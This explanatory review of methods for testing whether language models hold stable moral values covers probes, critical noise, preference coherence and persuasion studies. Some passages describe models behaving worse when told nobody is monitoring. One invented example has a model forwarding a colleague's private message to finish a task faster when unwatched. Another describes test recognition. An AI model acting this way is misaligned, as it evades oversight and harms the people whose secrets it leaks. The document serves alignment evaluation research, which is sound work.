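1. **Measure the lexical floor.** Train a word-count classifier on the same sentences, and keep both halves of each pair together. If it does as well as the probe, the probe is no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.
2. **Hold out a construction.** Compare the probe with a classifier trained on averaged embeddings as well as one trained on word counts. Add pairs that contain the same words in a different order.
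3. **Test non-moral sentences.** Use breaches of etiquette, careless mistakes and emotional events that involve no wrongdoing. If the probe classes them as moral, describe it as a probe for evaluation or emotion.
4. **Change the cue word.** If the prompt contains "morally" or "wrong", replace the word and check that the result survives.
5. **Check the position.** At the token of interest, confirm that known moral directions score clearly above random ones before interpreting a low score.
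6. **Remove the information.** Suppress the probe's direction, retrain the probe, and repeat until it fails. Compare the change in the model's answers with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.
7. **Copy or add the information.** Use cases where the answer could move either way, test several layers, and choose the best layer on different cases from those used to report the effect. Include random directions of equal length and non-moral questions.
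8. **Measure critical noise.** Use the probe that passed the earlier controls, in the same model and at the same token. A result from a base model needs repeating in the assistant before it can support a claim about the assistant's verdicts.

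## Whether a stable judgement shows a value

Flip rates and critical noise measure how hard it is to change a judgement. People who run these tests usually also want to know what a model values, for example whether it values honesty or opposes cruelty. Here, a model has a value if it is disposed to keep its judgement when irrelevant details change, revise it when relevant details change, and act on it. A model that values honesty would condemn a lie regardless of the weather that day, judge it differently if the lie saved someone's life, and avoid lying even when a lie would help it finish a task. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

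The first two parts match what Libert and colleagues call a coherent policy. The third comes from the philosophical distinction between understanding moral concepts and shaping one's behaviour by them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, uses this distinction in a survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. It proposes four marks of a reasonable agent: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats morally similar situations alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. A stability test covers only the third mark. Of the 69 papers, 28 measured consistency and 33 asked models for their reasons, but none checked whether those reasons had produced the verdicts.

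### What passing and failing are worth

If a remark about the weather can reverse a model's verdict on a lie, the verdict can't reliably guide what the model does, because such remarks are common in ordinary conversation. Stability is therefore necessary for having a value, which makes failing a stability test more informative than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with a certain value would pass the test, and so would 60% of models without it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the value by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. A pass would be stronger evidence if fewer models without the value passed.

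Libert and colleagues give two possible explanations when a model fails a stability test. The model may have an underlying policy that the wording of a question partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. Better training could help in the first case. In the second, they argue, training the model's outputs would not be enough, and developers would have to restrict the settings in which they use the model.

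*DeepSteer* uses the phrase "robust, deeply embedded representations" for layers with high critical noise. "Robust" restates the measurement, but "deeply embedded" suggests something about how the model acquired the distinction or how much depends on it, and critical noise measures neither.

### Unstable reasoning and persuasion

Stability tests would be more useful if instability also predicted other weaknesses. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), in which GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral questions in four steps. At each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55%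 to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of the reasoning trajectories.

Huang and colleagues then took 20 consistent and 20 drifting trajectories from the two open models and tried three ways of persuading the model to change its conclusion in each.

| Persuasion attempt | Consistent trajectories that flipped | Drifting trajectories that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to consequences | 40% | 80% |
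| Appeal to emotion | 70% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |
| All attempts | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Drifting trajectories were 1.29 times as likely to flip (p = 0.015), a difference of 12 flips in 60 attempts. The p-value was calculated as if the attempts were independent, although each trajectory supplied three of them. A flip means only that the model reported a full or partial change of judgement.

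Most of the difference comes from appeals to consequences. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, so a trajectory that changes theory may often have given weight to consequences already. The model would then accept an appeal to consequences more easily, even if its reasoning were no weaker in general.

Switching between theories isn't necessarily a fault either. When Huang and colleagues restricted six OpenAI models to one theory, accuracy with step-by-step prompts fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. The study also added no noise to the activations it compared, so it can't show that models with a low-critical-noise layer are easy to persuade, but it gives researchers a reason to test for that link.

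### The dispute over coherent preferences

In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether language models have stable preferences at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that they do. They described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a number for how much the model prefers it. The probability of choosing x over y is then

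P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(sₓ² + sᵧ²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, s² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for noisy probes. The better this formula predicts new choices, the more coherent the preferences.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

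Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries but added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons among 11 countries. Without that option, it favoured some countries again. Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

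The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and a trained denial would look the same as real indifference. The experiment also tested only one finding in one model, not the coherence of choices across 500 outcomes. But it does show that a forced choice can make a preference appear where the model would otherwise express none. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

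Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, later found real but unreliable structure in models' moral choices. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong broke one of seven moral principles, which gave 21 pairs of principles. They repeated the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, producing 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. Only eight sets fitted when the required probability was 90%.

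Random choices would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time, since there are 7! possible rankings and 2²¹ possible patterns of choice (this calculation is not in the paper). Given the 36 sets, the models were clearly not choosing at random. But a ranking can also come from a bias towards one position. If every pair listed the principles in the same overall order, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing that order would reverse the ranking.

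Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles swapping places, but others were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Averaging hid much of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Mazeika and colleagues also combined both orders, which properly cancels a bias towards one position. But the result describes a model's overall tendency, and the model may not follow that ranking in a given choice.

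Coherent preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then gave each model writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. Other models compared the texts without being shown the promise.

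| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. Their texts got worse when success would fund something harmful, which gives more support to the idea that models have values. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than from the measured preferences. Even if preferences don't affect writing quality, they might still affect other behaviour, such as advice or refusals.

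### Recognising cruelty and opposing it

A torturer has to know what hurts. An agent that seeks cruelty therefore needs to tell cruel acts from kind ones just as well as an agent that avoids it, and critical noise can't distinguish between the two. Suppose that a layer represents cruelty by the total w · h, and that later layers use it to score a possible action:

score = c (w · h)

If higher totals mean more cruelty, a model with a negative c avoids cruel actions, one with a positive c favours them, and one with c = 0 chooses actions without using the total. All three have the same margins and σ*. Psychologists discuss a similar gap between judgement and action in people. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reviews the suggestion that people high in psychopathy can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly.

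Researchers can reply that they have other ways to estimate c. Steering along a moral direction shows which way the answers move, and a stated judgement shows whether the model condemns the act. This reply rebuts the claim that the tests detect only recognition, but a model can condemn cruelty in an answer without avoiding it in its behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour and does not predict it.

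The size of this gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models had almost identical value preferences across everyday scenarios, with correlations of about 1.0. The models did at most 6.6% worse when they had to act as a person who held a given value than when they had to pick the action that best reflected it. Both tasks involve choosing an action in a written scenario, so the gap could be larger in real work.

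### Rigid verdicts and memorised phrases

A model's judgement can also be stable because the model misses a change in meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping most of the words. In one, a person always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves", which the new version changed to "buying food for their children". People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, from clear approval to slight disapproval, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.7 to 3.81. On a test that counted only changed verdicts, the model would have appeared more stable than the people.

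A moral judgement may be stable because the model has learned a phrase such as "paying your debts is good" and repeats the verdict attached to it. The 2026 overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this as the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The term comes from a recent proposal by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence. High critical noise doesn't rule out memorisation, although the one small training experiment on declarations such as "Stealing is wrong" lowered σ* slightly.

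The best way to test whether a stable judgement reflects more than a memorised rule is to pair every irrelevant edit with a relevant one. In one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised an elderly customer who had already declined an upgrade because she was short of money. It recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when the cost was half her monthly pension. A memorised rule about selling could not easily produce this pattern.

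The same model was rigid in another scenario, where a customer asked a financial company how it used personal data. Claude gave the details in nearly every run, whatever the data. It sometimes insisted on giving them even after the legal department had warned of errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. The published score implies that Claude chose correctly in about 71.5% of the runs where everyone agreed on what to do. Half of those runs called for disclosing the details and half for withholding them. If Claude got every disclosure run right, it withheld the details in only 43% of the others.

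Libert and colleagues warn that training a model to do well on their measures might encourage rigid rule-following, because holding a firm preference is the easiest way to score well on three of the four.

### Reasonable changes of mind

A changed verdict in a balanced dilemma may not be a fault. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so a good test should look for unreasonable verdicts instead of departures from one correct answer. Verdicts flip most often in ambiguous cases, and a low flip rate there could be a sign of false certainty. Human judgements are not perfectly steady either. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and tried to explain why their answers changed.

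This objection doesn't excuse every change, because reasonable variation should still have a pattern. Suppose that a model sometimes puts fairness first and sometimes loyalty, but always follows some complete ranking. If it then judges x worse than y 90% of the time, and y worse than z 90% of the time, it must judge x worse than z at least 80% of the time. The general rule is

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

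Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings could explain the models' choices in only 13 of the 60 sets. A researcher can also check what triggers a change in verdict. An even split between two defensible verdicts may be acceptable, but the verdict shouldn't depend on which option comes first. Clear cases avoid the problem, since few reasons could justify changing a verdict on gratuitous cruelty.

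### Noise, arguments and temptation

Real attempts to corrupt a model, such as an argument or a bribe, push its activations in a particular direction, unlike Gaussian noise. A push straight towards a probe's boundary crosses it if the push is slightly longer than the margin. With 2,048 coordinates and equal margins, random noise at the critical level is about 180 times as long as the margin.

For a linear probe, the margin determines both the amount of random noise and the length of the targeted push needed to change the judgement, so a layer that needs twice as much noise also needs a push twice as long. Critical noise is therefore also an indirect measure of resistance to targeted pushes. It is still unknown whether real arguments move activations in the direction of a targeted push, and how far. Measuring the activations before and after a persuasive message would show this.

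Tests that use real pressure avoid the question of whether a stable judgement shows a value. In one such test, *DeepSteer* gives a model the same borderline requests with and without an instruction to play a ruthless consultant, an amoral researcher, a fictional villain or a historical spy. It then measures how much more often the model complies when playing a role.

### Base models

Most of the noise results come from base models, which can write as a saint or a murderer equally readily. A base model has no settled character, so it is unclear whose value a stable representation would show. The problem is milder for assistants, but they can also argue from several incompatible moral viewpoints.

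*DeepSteer* focuses on base models to find out what pre-training contributes, because later training changes the representations. There is some evidence that this contribution matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after assistant training but didn't disappear.

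Pre-training can therefore leave tendencies that remain in the finished assistant. This doesn't mean the base model held a value. In their abstract, Tice and colleagues report nothing about resistance to noise. Measuring σ* in their base models and misbehaviour in the resulting assistants would test whether σ* predicts misbehaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might give steady, correct answers because it recognises a moral test. Its answers would then show how it behaves when tested. Moral dilemmas, particularly well-known ones, are easy to recognise, and rewording them may not make them look less like test questions.

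*DeepSteer* tests whether a model behaves differently when watched by making identical borderline requests under two system prompts, one implying that someone is monitoring the model and the other that nobody is. A large difference in compliance is strong evidence that the model's good behaviour depends on being watched. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both prompts as tests. This problem is less likely to affect probed judgements, at least when the probe is applied to a base model processing plain sentences rather than answering questions, but only because probing doesn't measure the model's behaviour.

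### One model, three tests

An invented example shows how the results fit together. A researcher wants to know whether an open-weights assistant values keeping people's secrets. The researcher writes 200 clear cases in which someone reveals a friend's secret for fun, and runs all three tests on them.

| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | An identical rerun changes 2% of verdicts, irrelevant edits change 3%, and adding that the friend had given permission changes 85% | The stated judgement is steady and responds to consent |
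| Adding noise to saved activations | The probe is 94% accurate, a word-count classifier 80%; RMS-normalised σ* is 12 at layer 10 | Layer 10 separates betrayed secrets from kept ones by a wide margin |
| Adding noise at layer 10 while the model runs | The preference for the expected answer falls by 60% on moral questions and by 50% on control questions | The answers depend on layer 10, mostly in a way that isn't specific to morality |

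The text edits are the best evidence of a value, because they cover the first two parts of the definition. The difference between 2% and 3% is only two cases, too few to show that irrelevant details matter. If permission had changed just 5% of the verdicts, the same low flip rate would have suggested rigidity.

The result for saved activations would be the same in a model that favoured betrayal. It is useful only alongside the other two results, as a sign of where the model might store the information behind its verdicts. The third test supports that idea only weakly, since five sixths of the effect also appears on questions unrelated to morality. A better check would be to remove the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

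None of the three tests measures how the model acts. Suppose the researcher gives the model an office task that it could finish faster by forwarding a colleague's private message. It forwards the message in 3 of 100 runs when the prompt mentions monitoring, and in 40 of 100 when the prompt says that nobody will check. The model's judgement about secrets is stable but doesn't reliably guide what it does, so the model lacks the value in the sense used here.

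If the counts had been 3 and 4 instead, and had stayed low under other wordings of the task, the researcher could reasonably say that the model values keeping secrets in office work of this kind. Extending the claim to medical records or military plans would take new tests. Libert and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for coherence in the chemical leak scenario and 0.21 in the financial data scenario.
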